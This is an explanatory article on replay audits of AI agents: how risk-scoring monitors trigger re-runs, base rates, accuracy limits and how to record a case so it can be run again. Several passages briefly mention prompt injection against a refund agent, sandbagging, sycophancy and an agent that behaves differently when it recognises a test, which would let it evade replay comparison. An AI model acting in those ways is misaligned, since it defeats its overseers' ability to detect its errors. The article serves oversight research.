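# Replay-based auditing of AI agents: when a monitor should trigger a re-run, and what it costs

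## Basic terms of replay and monitoring

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step. It reads a request, calls tools such as a database lookup or a payment service, reads the results, and continues until it gives an answer or takes an action. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and sort financial alerts, and some of that work is wrong. A replay audit is one way to find the errors. The operator runs a case again, once or several times, and judges the original result by comparing it with the new ones.

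Replaying every case can roughly double an operator's costs, because a second run can cost as much as the first. It is cheaper to use a monitor, a less expensive check that gives each case a risk score, and replay only the cases whose scores pass a threshold. The terms used for replay and monitoring can be confusing, because researchers use "replay" for operations that have little in common, and a monitor that sounds accurate can still raise mostly false alarms.

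### What a case consists of

A case is one task given to an agent, with its inputs, its steps and its final answer or action. The inputs include much more than the user's message. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) write an agent's state as S = (G, C, M, Tools, E). In their example of a refund dispute, G is the goal of settling the dispute and C is the conversation so far. M is what the agent has retrieved (the refund policy and the account history). Tools are the lookup, refund, credit and escalation functions, and E is the environment (the order database, the clock and the support queue).

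In each round, the agent builds a prompt from its state and passes it to the model. Software turns the model's output into an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent adds the observation to its state before the next round. So if an operator sends the same customer message a week later, after the order has shipped and a colleague has edited the policy, the operator is running a different case.

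### Why two runs of the same case differ

Even if the operator restores all of it, the runs can still differ because of how a language model writes. It produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and a decoder picks one. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example in which the refund agent has four possible next moves: look up the order (0.637), escalate the case (0.202), ask for clarification (0.142), or deny the request (0.019). A decoder that draws at random according to these probabilities will start with the lookup in roughly two runs out of three and deny the request outright in about one in fifty. Each pick becomes part of the text for the next step, so one early difference can change the rest of the run.

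Setting the temperature to zero does not make a hosted model repeatable in practice. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the decoder always takes the most probable token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers round when they add, so the order of addition changes the last digits of a sum. A server that processes many users' requests together picks the order according to the shape of the batch, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a last digit can decide between them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this numerical noise on several kinds of chip and found it negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent choosing between two plausible next actions is in that middle range.

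A fixed seed makes a model's random draws repeat, which helps with replay only under narrow conditions. Two copies of a model will pick the same token at every step if they have the same weights, start from the same text, do exactly the same arithmetic and use the same stream of random numbers. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly. But a seed does not control what a database row contains or whether a tool times out.

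An agent's results vary far more between runs on single tasks than in average score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs, in which three models were run in two different agent programs, at two temperature settings, ten times each over 500 software-repair tasks. For any one configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the spread. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five tries and only 15.5% in all five. It therefore solved about 37% of tasks in some of the five tries but not all. For a stronger agent, built on Devstral-2, that share was 27%.

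*ORAgentBench* (2026) reports some more reassuring results. Across three runs of a newer agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro inside the coding tool Claude Code, the standard deviation of the pass rate was at most 0.065 at any level of difficulty. But pass rates are also averages, which can stay the same while the results of individual cases change. In an example chosen to illustrate such variation in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. An auditor examines single cases, and so has to expect that a second run will sometimes disagree with the first even when nothing was wrong with the first.

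### Playback, fresh re-run and counterfactual replay

Playback reproduces a recorded run from its stored outputs without calling the model again. It is useful for establishing what happened, but it cannot show what the agent would do on another try.

A fresh re-run starts the case again from the same point with new model calls. The operator must decide whether the agent will call live tools or receive the recorded responses. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out that these two options test different things when a live tool's data have changed. The agent may also make a tool call that it did not make in the first run, so an operator who uses recorded responses needs a rule for calls with no recorded match.

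Counterfactual replay restores a run to a chosen point, changes one thing and lets the run continue. Shah's example is again a refund agent. A customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and pay in full. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The payment does the harm, but the agent decided to make it one step earlier. To find the step that led to the bad outcome, Shah's software goes back to each step in turn, has the model choose again, runs forward many times and counts how often the outcome is still bad. The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or swap the model.

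Shah uses the term "null intervention" for letting the agent choose again with nothing altered. This re-run also serves as a control, or paired placebo. If half the runs succeed with nothing changed, a repair that rescues half of them has achieved nothing. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) separates the part of such a replay before the chosen point, which comes from the record after a strict match, from the part after it, which is live and may differ. A counterfactual replay is in effect playback up to the change and a fresh run from there on.

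Published papers do not follow these distinctions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a "mock" mode that freezes the tools and runs the model again. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, September 2026) has a "mocked" mode that does nearly the reverse, freezing the model and sending the tool calls to the live environment. Its "exact" mode runs both the model and the tools again. A month later, the same project's description of its run recorder, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), lists an "exact" mode that runs nothing and only reports whether a run would be eligible.

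*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) distinguishes replay from re-execution. Faramesh is a gate between an agent and its tools that permits, defers or denies each proposed action. Its replay checks a stored action against the policy again, possibly with a newer policy or a different system state, and returns a verdict without processing a prompt or calling a tool. An operator can use it to learn whether last month's refund would have passed under this month's limit, but not whether the agent would propose that refund again. Khatchadourian defines replay as repeated execution followed by comparison, which barely overlaps with Fatmi's definition, so a claim that a system "supports replay" is of little use unless readers know whether the model runs.

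### Replay as evidence and replay as remedy

The same fresh re-run can be used as evidence about the original run or as a remedy that replaces it. Suppose the agent refused a refund and a second run grants it. If the operator treats the re-run as evidence, they leave the refusal in place, note the disagreement and find out which run was right. If they treat it as a remedy, they pay the customer.

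Replay used as a remedy is a retry: the second run replaces the first, but it is not more accurate just because it came later. If the first run correctly refused a request, a retry that complies replaces a correct result with a wrong one. When replay is used as evidence, the operator compares the two runs before acting. Agreement between them can mislead because, as Khatchadourian notes, an agent that always gives the same wrong answer agrees with itself perfectly. Still, the operator has both runs to examine instead of only the later one.

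Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, says that a changed step must not overwrite the original event, and that later events must be explicitly assigned to the old branch or the new one. Otherwise the log can mix events from two separate runs and still look consistent. Jarmak also describes how repeating a step can repeat its external effects. Suppose a worker asks a code host to merge a change, and the host merges it, but the worker crashes before recording the success. The replacement worker finds the step unfinished and sends the request again. If the request were to a payment service, the payment would go through twice unless both requests carried the same identifier and the service recognised the duplicate. A replay meant only as evidence has no reason to contact the live payment service.

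### From record to action

A hypothetical refund agent at an online shop decides 10,000 cases a day and gets 2% of them wrong. In one case, a customer reports that a parcel never arrived, and the agent refuses the refund.

The system records the message, the policy text the agent retrieved, each tool call and its result, the model version, and the agent's refusal. The monitor, which might be a smaller model or a set of rules, reads this record and scores it, say at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above the threshold of 0.6, so the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm triggers a fresh re-run on the saved order data, with the payment tool disconnected, and this time the agent grants the refund.

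The next step is to compare the runs using a comparison rule, which defines which differences count as a disagreement. Here the decisions differ, so almost any rule would flag the case. In other cases, the result often depends on the rule. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 synthetic data-repair cases. All three runs reached the same decision on 84% of the cases, but they called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. For the same agent, a rule that compares decisions would therefore flag 16% of the cases, while a rule that compares tool order would flag 74%. If the rule flags a disagreement, the operator keeps the refusal, reverses it or passes the case to a person.

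### Alarms, base rates and thresholds

A monitor can miss a wrong case or flag a right one, so two rates are needed to describe its errors. The true-positive rate is the share of wrong cases that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of right cases that do. We assume the shop's monitor has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, which are invented like the other figures in the example.

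Of the day's 10,000 cases, 200 are wrong and 9,800 are right. The monitor catches 160 of the wrong cases (80%) and misses 40. It also raises false alarms on 490 of the right cases (5%). Of its 650 alarms, 160 are real, or about one in four.

About one alarm in four is real, though people tend to expect nearer 80%. The share is this low because of the base rate, the share of cases that are wrong before anyone looks at a score. Right cases outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so false alarms on 5% of the right cases outnumber real alarms on 80% of the wrong ones. The odds that an alarm is real equal the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of those two rates: 2/98 × 80/5 is about 0.33, or one real alarm for every three false. With the same monitor, 64% of alarms would be real if the agent erred in 10% of cases, and 3% if it erred in 0.2%. Overall accuracy is no help as a summary here, because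 the shop's monitor classifies 94.7% of cases correctly, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would manage 98%.

The operator can do little to change the base rate without improving the agent, but can move the threshold. The low and high settings below are also invented values for the same monitor.

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Wrong cases with an alarm | Right cases with an alarm | Wrong cases missed | Alarms that are real |
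|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20% | 190 | 1,960 | 10 | 9% |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 40 | 25% |
| High | 60% | 1% | 120 | 98 | 80 | 55% |

The last column is an average over all alarms at a given setting, so it overstates the failure probability of cases near the threshold. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 432 alarms, of which 40 (about 9%) are real. Lowering it again to the low setting adds 1,500 more, of which 30 (2%) are real, no better than picking cases at random from the day's pile. The decision to replay a given case should depend on that case's own failure probability, π, which is the probability that the case is wrong given its score. How high π must be to justify a replay depends on the cost of a replay and the cost of a wrong refund.

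The example states the base rate, but in practice an operator doesn't know it and can't work it out from the alarms alone. An agent that never made a mistake would also produce 650 alarms a day if its monitor had a false-positive rate of 6.5%. To tell the two situations apart, the operator has to check some cases chosen without regard to their scores, including cases that raised no alarm.

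## What a second run shows that the transcript does not

The monitor in the refund example reads a transcript, which records one run's messages, tool calls, results and final answer. A transcript is enough to catch many errors. If the policy allows refunds within 30 days and the agent refuses one on day 12, anyone with the transcript and the policy can find the mistake. But suppose the agent tells a customer that their parcel went to 14 Mill Lane, and the address came from another customer's record. Reading the transcript more carefully would not reveal the error, because the sentence would be the same if the address were the customer's own.

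### Faults that exist only between two runs

The answer in the Mill Lane case was wrong because it depended on another customer's data. To check for this dependence, the operator can change the other customer's data, run the request again and see whether the address changes. Computer scientists call the requirement that no such dependence exist a 2-safety hyperproperty, because a violation appears only in a pair of runs. Several other worries about AI agents also concern what the agent would have done if one input had been different. An agent may behave differently when it believes that someone is observing it, underperform on purpose in a test (sandbagging), or agree with whatever opinion the user has just expressed (sycophancy).

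To test whether an answer depends on something it should not, the operator needs a counterfactual replay that changes only that thing. A fresh re-run with nothing changed might fetch the same stranger's address again, and the two matching answers would look like confirmation.

### The limit on a single transcript

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) works out how well a monitor can do with one transcript. It uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty transcripts the monitor blocks and the share of clean transcripts it approves. A monitor that guesses, or always gives the same verdict, scores 50%.

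The limit depends on how different faulty and clean transcripts are. Take any set of possible transcripts, and compare the probability that a clean run produces one from the set with the probability that a faulty run does. The largest gap over all possible sets is the total variation distance, or TV. It is 0 when clean and faulty runs produce the same transcripts equally often, and 1 when they never produce the same transcript. For every monitor that reads a single transcript,

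balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2.

To prove this, let P₀ and P₁ be the probability distributions of transcripts from clean and faulty runs, and let A be the set of transcripts the monitor approves. The monitor approves a share P₀(A) of the clean transcripts and blocks a share 1 − P₁(A) of the faulty ones. These shares average 1/2 + (P₀(A) − P₁(A))/2, and by definition P₀(A) − P₁(A) cannot exceed TV. A monitor reaches the limit if it approves exactly the transcripts that are more probable under clean runs than under faulty ones.

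Suppose that 30% of the shop's leaks are obvious, such as a blood group where an address should be, and the other 70% show a plausible address. Then TV is 0.3 and the limit is 65%. The best monitor flags the obvious leaks and approves everything else, so it classifies 30% of the faulty transcripts and 100% of the clean ones correctly.

The inequality is a classical result, as Xu acknowledges. For monitoring, it means a stronger model cannot help when TV is 0. However, TV depends on what the transcript records. If the shop's system logged which customer record each value came from, leaked and clean transcripts would differ, TV would rise, and one run might be enough.

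### An imagined second run and an executed one

Xu tested language models as monitors on 40 kinds of personal detail, each with four equally plausible values. In each trial, a program drew two different values and flipped a coin to decide which belonged to the customer. The assistant then stated either the customer's own value or the foreign one. Because of the coin flip, the value in a transcript is no more likely to be foreign than the customer's own, so TV is exactly 0.

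In an earlier version of the test, the value pairs were hand-written, and two frontier models judged all 40 impossible to decide from one transcript. Xu then used a statistical test and found a flaw that both models had missed. The foreign value was the larger, later or higher-ranked one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance by guessing that the larger value was foreign. Three of Xu's own findings no longer held once the flaw was fixed.

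The nine models tested as monitors include Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Mistral Small 3.2, a DeepSeek chat model, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They were already old when the paper appeared in September 2026. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and Mistral Small 3.2 in June 2025. The limit applies to any model, but newer models might score differently below it.

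Xu varied both what the monitor had besides the transcript and whether its instructions included an explicit rule for comparing the values. The table shows average balanced accuracy.

| What the monitor has | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (the monitor imagines the second run) |
| An executed second run, with the other customer's data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
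| The customer's true value, from storage (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

In the imagined condition, the monitor had to predict what a second run would produce and apply the rule to its own prediction. The predictions matched the real second run 1.2% of the time, while picking one of the four values at random would have matched 25% of the time. Usually the model repeated the value it had seen. At least for these models, more reasoning about one transcript does not replace a second run, and when TV is 0, the limit means it cannot do so for any model.

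The rule made about as much difference as the second run. One model was given the customer's true value and still scored 49%, because it had no instruction to compare. Missing instructions also explained much of the error in a separate test with TV at 1, where every leak was a value of the wrong type ("your delivery address is O+"). A 20-line program scored 100% on these, while the nine models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Adding a sentence telling the monitor to check the value's type raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. An operator should try better instructions before paying for replays, since some of what a monitor misses is already in the transcript.

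The bottom row of the table also gives a reason not to replay. When the shop has the customer's address in its database, comparing the answer with that record is more accurate than a second run and costs less. Replay is useful for answers that have no stored reference.

Xu let the monitors answer "cannot verify" on cases that one transcript could not settle, but on average they did so only 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B instead approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean sessions. An operator who saw only the verdicts would think one monitor was permissive and the other strict, and would have no sign that neither had enough evidence to decide.

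Xu repeated the comparison in three other settings. For sycophancy, the second run reversed the opinion that the user had stated. Models scored 49.6% with one transcript and 83.9% with an executed pair and a rule, but individual models now ranged from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). In the second setting, agent transcripts 16 turns long, models scored 86.3% with the pair and a rule. As transcripts grew from 2 turns to 64, five of seven models held steady or improved, while Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points. The third setting used a real caching flaw in a production inference server, which let one customer's request receive another's cached value. Models scored 92.6% there with the pair and a rule.

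The value of an executed second run is thus fairly well established for leaks, but an operator has to test each monitor on the type of fault and length of case it will face. Xu did not test the harder problems of sandbagging and behaviour under observation. If an agent can recognise a replay as a test, both runs show its behaviour under observation, so comparing them will not reveal how it behaves unobserved.

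### How many runs are enough

Even an executed second run can miss a leak if it happens to produce the same value as the first. Suppose the agent always leaks, and each run draws the other customer's value independently from four equally likely ones. Each later run then has a one in four chance of matching the first, so the probability that all k runs match, counting the first, is (1/4)^(k−1). This is 25% for two runs, 1.6% for four, and less than 0.01% for eight.

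If clean cases never raise a false alarm, balanced accuracy is the average of 100% and the share of leaks caught. Two runs catch 75% of leaks, so their balanced accuracy is 87.5%. Xu let the assistant reword its answers freely between runs, and set the monitors either to compare only the stated value or to block on any difference.

| Balanced accuracy | 2 runs | 4 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
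| Calculated | 87.5% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Measured, comparing the stated value | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Measured, told to block on any difference | 78.9% | 91.9% | 91.2% |

Going from two runs to four removes almost all of the misses, while going from four to eight adds only about half a percentage point and doubles the number of runs to pay for. These figures depend on how many values are possible. With only two, such as "refund" and "refuse", a pair of runs agrees by chance half the time, and it takes seven runs to bring the chance that they all agree below 2%.

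The scores in the last row are higher than the instruction to block on any difference should produce. Rewording makes nearly every pair of runs differ, so a monitor that followed the instruction would block almost everything and score about 50%. Six of the seven models did not follow it and compared the values instead. Qwen-2.5-72B followed it and scored 55% with two runs and 54% with eight.

These leaks are easy to detect because changing the other customer's data usually changes the answer. Many other faults only change how often the agent gives each answer. Suppose the agent refuses half of borderline refund requests, but 60% when the customer's name suggests a particular nationality. One pair of runs provides very little evidence of this difference, because refusals and approvals are common under both names. Xu proves that telling identical behaviour from a shift of size ε takes on the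 order of 1/ε² runs for each version of the case, even when there are only two possible answers. If both versions can produce the same answers, no finite number of runs makes the conclusion certain.

The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the shift because the random error in a refusal rate measured over k runs shrinks only with the square root of k. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs. For rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two measured rates is √(0.5/k). For a real shift of 10 percentage points to be twice this error, the shop needs 200 runs with each name. A shift of 5 points needs 800, and a shift of 1 point needs 20,000. Even with these numbers of runs, if the shop acts only on measured differences above two standard errors, it will miss the corresponding shift about half the time.

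The same arithmetic applies to benchmark scores. According to the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement in a coding agent's score takes about 9 runs of 500 tasks each. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36 such runs.

No operator will run one refund request 400 times, but the shop can replay several hundred different requests once each with the name changed, then compare the refusal rates in the original runs and the replays. This can show that the agent treats the names differently, but not which of the refused customers would otherwise have got their money.

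### Choosing what to compare

More runs help little if the monitor compares the wrong part of the reply. In another of Xu's tests, the assistant's reply gave the requested detail and mentioned a second in passing, and the leak could be in either. When the monitors compared only the requested detail, they caught 99.7% of the leaks there but only 1.4% of the leaks in the passing remark, and they flagged 0.9% of clean traffic. When they counted any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks in the passing remark but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic.

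Neither rule is much use by itself. In the shop's example, the monitor at the middle threshold raises 490 false alarms a day. If replays under the broad rule flag 75.7% of correct cases here too, they clear only about 120 of these alarms and leave 370 for someone to examine. The narrow rule clears nearly all 490, but it also clears leaks in any part of the reply that it ignores. More runs do not help, because the rule ignores the same part every time. GPT-4o was the only model with results between these extremes, with 6% false alarms and 40% of the leaks in the passing remark caught.

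Xu's mathematics explains why the trade-off is so steep. Suppose each of a reply's m parts differs between two clean runs with probability q. A rule that flags any difference will flag a clean case with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m, which is 75% with ten parts and q at 13%. Checking fewer parts lowers the false alarms but misses leaks in the others. If a leak is equally likely to be in any of the ten, checking seven gives the best balanced accuracy, which is still only 63%. If q falls to 1%, checking all ten gives 95%.

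Reducing harmless variation is therefore more useful than searching for the best set of parts to watch. One way to reduce it is to compare extracted values instead of text, since "14 Mill Lane" is the same address in any sentence. The operator also needs to know how often two runs differ when nothing has changed, which a paired placebo measures.

Re-running an agent raises the question of whether to compare its actions as well as its answers. Requiring identical text is impractical for long runs, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding agents' runs diverge within the first few percent of their tokens. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the order in which an agent calls its tools from the arguments (inputs) it passes to them, and hypothesizes that the order is much more stable. In *DFAH-Bench* (2026), Khatchadourian reports measurements of this from newer models.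 In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked three times through 100 synthetic cases in which an agent triages a suspicious transaction or handles a faulty data record. For each case, Khatchadourian measured the share of runs that matched the most common result.

| What the rule compares | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
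| Tool names, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, this share can't fall below 33%, so the bottom row is closer to complete disagreement than it looks. The order of the tools varied too, though less than the arguments did. In about two thirds of the cases where all three decisions agreed, the full path still differed.

### Same decision, different path

A difference in path can be trivial or serious, and the decision alone does not show which. In Khatchadourian's earlier study of financial agents, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decisions far more often than its sequence of tool calls. In one case, labelled DQ-001, a data record contained a negative trade price, and the agent decided to quarantine it in all three runs. In the first run, the agent looked up the details of the exception, consulted earlier fixes twice, checked the reference data and called the tool that escalates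 a case to a human. In the other two runs, it checked the reference data earlier, consulted earlier fixes three times and did not escalate the case. Comparing only the decisions would miss this difference in escalation.

In case DQ-003 from *DFAH-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated every time. But in one run it searched the history of earlier fixes with a pattern that returned nothing, so that escalation rested on less evidence than the other two, where the search returned an entry covering 50 similar cases. The model also gave the human different written reasons for escalating across the three runs, which a strict comparison counts as a disagreement even if the rewording is harmless.

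The reverse also happens. In the earlier study, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, followed the same tool sequence in every run of three compliance cases but reached different decisions. An operator comparing only the tool sequences would have missed these differences.

The right comparison depends on the audit's purpose. Comparing the decision and the amount is enough to establish whether the customer gets the refund, but to establish whether the agent checked the account before paying, the rule has to compare tool calls and their arguments. Khatchadourian suggests giving inspection priority to cases where every run reaches the same decision but the path varies. This is a reasonable way to find shortcuts, but with these two models it would send most cases to a reviewer, and Khatchadourian did not measure how many of the differences mattered.

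The records of repeated runs can also match from start to finish and still be missing tool calls. In a test with two small local models, Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or all the tool calls from the records of 48 runs. The records in every group of three runs still agreed perfectly, because the same calls were missing from all three. Comparing them with a separate log kept by the software that executes the calls revealed every deletion.

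### When the same error comes back

A second run can mislead by differing from the first for no important reason, or by repeating the same mistake. Suppose a wrong answer recurs with probability 0.9 on each independent re-run. The chance that every re-run repeats it is 0.9³, or 73%, for three re-runs and 43% for eight. It takes 22 re-runs to bring this chance below 10%.

Agreement between runs is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that right answers recur more reliably than wrong ones. About 25% of the shop's alarms at the middle threshold concern wrong cases. Suppose right answers recur with probability 0.95 on each re-run and wrong ones with probability 0.9. If three re-runs all agree with the original, the probability that the case is wrong falls only from 25% to 22%, which hardly justifies three replays. If wrong answers recur only half the time, it falls to about 5%.

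Re-runs will probably miss more real errors than the 73% example suggests, because the recurrence rate differs between cases. An average rate of 0.9 could mean that 80% of the wrong cases repeat their error every time and the other 20% repeat it half the time. Three re-runs would then all repeat the error in 82.5% of wrong cases, and eight would in 80%, compared with 43% for eight re-runs at a uniform rate of 0.9. Replays after the first few would therefore reveal few additional errors.

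*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for this pattern in question answering. It analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered each multiple-choice science question 50 times. The most common answer was wrong in 42 to 60% of runs. If every question had been equally hard and wrong answers had been spread evenly over the options, this would have happened in at most 0.6% of runs in three of the four settings and 8.8% in the fourth. A simulation that made one wrong answer to each question more likely than the others, but otherwise kept the 50 answers independent, reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement seen in wrong runs. Independent re-runs therefore don't protect against this kind of error, because a question can lead the model to the same mistake each time.

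Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined such mistakes strictly, calling an error self-consistent only if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They tested Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models on trivia and science questions. As the models grew larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. A better model may therefore make fewer errors but repeat a larger share of them in a re-run.

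Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that scores an answer by how much repeated samples disagree. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, often worse than guessing. Poor performance is expected here because the detector relies on disagreement, and the samples all agree.

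That study used 2024-era models, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that three further samples all agreed with the original wrong answer in four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by a Claude Sonnet model. These counts are too small to give a rate, but they show that four matching answers can still be wrong.

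In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) studied 8,000 agent runs, with four models each answering 200 questions ten times. The questions required searching several documents. When three runs agreed, the answer was right 87 to 88% of the time for Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 74 to 82% for a single run. Roughly one in eight of the agreed answers was still wrong, and the three runs agreed on only 54 to 62% of the questions. Agreement was nearly worthless for Gemini 3 Pro, whose agreed answers were right 73.4% of the time, compared with 72.2% for its answers overall.

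Taking the majority answer of three runs helped even less, by at most 2 points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions, which commit the agent to a wrong course and which it tends to repeat in each run. Mehta counted a task as consistently wrong if the majority answer was wrong and the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions. Such tasks made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's, so replay would expose a much larger share of Llama's errors, even though Claude is more accurate. For about 30% of the hard questions that agents consistently appeared to get wrong, the answer differed from the expected one only in wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

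A model can even be more consistent because it is wrong more often. *DFAH-Bench* compared two automatic gates that decide whether a banking agent may take an action. Khatchadourian wrote 108 test situations with explicit rules that determined the right verdict, and put each to both gates three times. The gate that picked from fixed categories was more consistent than the gate built on a general language model (98.7% agreement against 93.1%), but it gave the right verdict only 54.5% of the time, against 82.6%. It was wrong all three times on 46 situations, against 9 for the language-model gate.

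Using a different model for the re-run helps only sometimes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The results differ partly because free-text questions allow many wrong answers and multiple-choice questions only a few. An agent that must either refund or refuse has only one wrong option, so two models that both get the case wrong have necessarily made the same decision.

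Longer tasks also appear better suited to replay. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into bias, which recurs from run to run, and variance, which does not. They used at least 30 samples per question, with models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even when they compared runs with many actions to runs with few on the same software task. Larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy.

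This can be reconciled with Mehta's results. Mehta's agents took four or five steps per question, while software tasks can take many more, and each step is another chance for two runs to diverge. Consistent with this, small early differences in Bjarnason and colleagues' coding runs grew into different ways of solving the task. So a re-run will probably reveal more about a long investigation than about a short decision such as a refund, where an agent that misreads the policy once is likely to misread it again.

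Each operator therefore has to measure its own recurrence rate. The shop could take 100 cases that people have already found to be wrong, restore each to its starting point and replay it three times. If the original error comes back every time in 70 of them, three unmodified re-runs will expose only about 30% of errors like these. More re-runs may expose some of the remaining 70%, but never the errors that recur on every run. The shop can do this test only if it saved enough of each case to replay it.

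## Recording a case so that it can be run again

To rerun a refused refund from the same starting point, the shop needs the exact model version, the wording of the refund policy that day and the state of the order database, some or all of which may be missing from the transcript. It has to save this information before the monitor scores the case, so it must record all 10,000 cases a day to be able to replay the 650 that are flagged.

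### What the record must contain

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, lists six preconditions for a counterfactual replay:

1. The exact model, with a version or checkpoint reference. A product name is not enough, because a provider can put a new version behind the same name.
2. The full context of the decision, including the tool definitions and any memory or policy text the agent had in front of it.
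3. The sampling controls, meaning the seed or sampling settings, or else a stated bound on how much the output varies. Khatchadourian advises saving both the settings the operator requested and those the software actually sent to the provider.
4. The monitor's view, which could be the agent's actions, its written reasoning, both, or a filtered version.
5. The permissions and policy in force, such as the largest refund the agent could pay without approval.
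6. A way to recreate the environment and the side effects of the agent's tools.

The list includes the monitor's view and the permissions because an operator can't change a condition that nobody recorded. To find out whether the monitor would have caught a case if it had also read the agent's reasoning, the shop has to know what the monitor read the first time. A plain fresh re-run of the agent doesn't need a record of the monitor's view. Solozobov's design also counts a piece of evidence only if the record ties it to the particular decision. For example, if the log holds three versions of the refund policy, the record has to show which one the agent retrieved.

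Solozobov wrote a program, called a probe, that checks records against these preconditions without re-running anything. It is designed to return a verdict for each decision (possible, degraded or impossible) and list the missing evidence. The paper gives no exact rule for separating degraded from impossible. For the shop, a missing seed would sensibly count as degraded, since the agent can still work through the case, and missing order data as impossible. A verdict of "possible" means only that the evidence is present, and someone still has to run the case to find out whether the replay works.

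No record that Solozobov scored met the six preconditions, but none could have passed, because the released probe never gives full marks for one of the items it checks. The probe also doesn't yet check four of the preconditions, and there were only four main records, one of them hand-built. The more useful finding is that all three real records named a model without giving its exact version. The version is easy to record at the time of the run, but may be impossible to recover a year later.

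### How a recorder works

A recorder sits between the agent and the services it calls. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, describes one called agrepl, which works at the level of network traffic:

1. The operator starts the agent through agrepl, which routes the agent's requests through a proxy, a program that relays traffic.
2. The proxy forwards each request to the real model or tool and saves the request together with the response.
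3. For a replay, agrepl starts the same agent program again with no access to the outside network.
4. When the program sends a request, agrepl computes a key from it, finds the saved request with the same key and returns the saved response.
5. The program acts on that response and sends its next request, until the run ends.

Mudasiru tested agrepl with 250 replays across five workloads and reports a fidelity of 1.0, the highest possible score. The median time per step fell by 98.3%, because looking up a result is much faster than calling a model.

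These figures show that the recorder works, but they are no evidence about the agent's judgment, because replay is "a lookup, not a re-execution," according to the *agrepl* page on GitHub. If the refund agent wrongly refused a customer, all 250 replays will repeat that refusal. Developers can still use agrepl to test changes to the surrounding code without paying for model calls.

A proxy handles only network traffic, so it misses anything the program gets from its own computer. If the agent's code writes the current time into each prompt, the replayed requests will differ from the saved ones and the lookup may fail. A small recorder on PyPI, the Python package index, therefore also saves every clock reading, random draw and generated identifier, and returns them in the original order.

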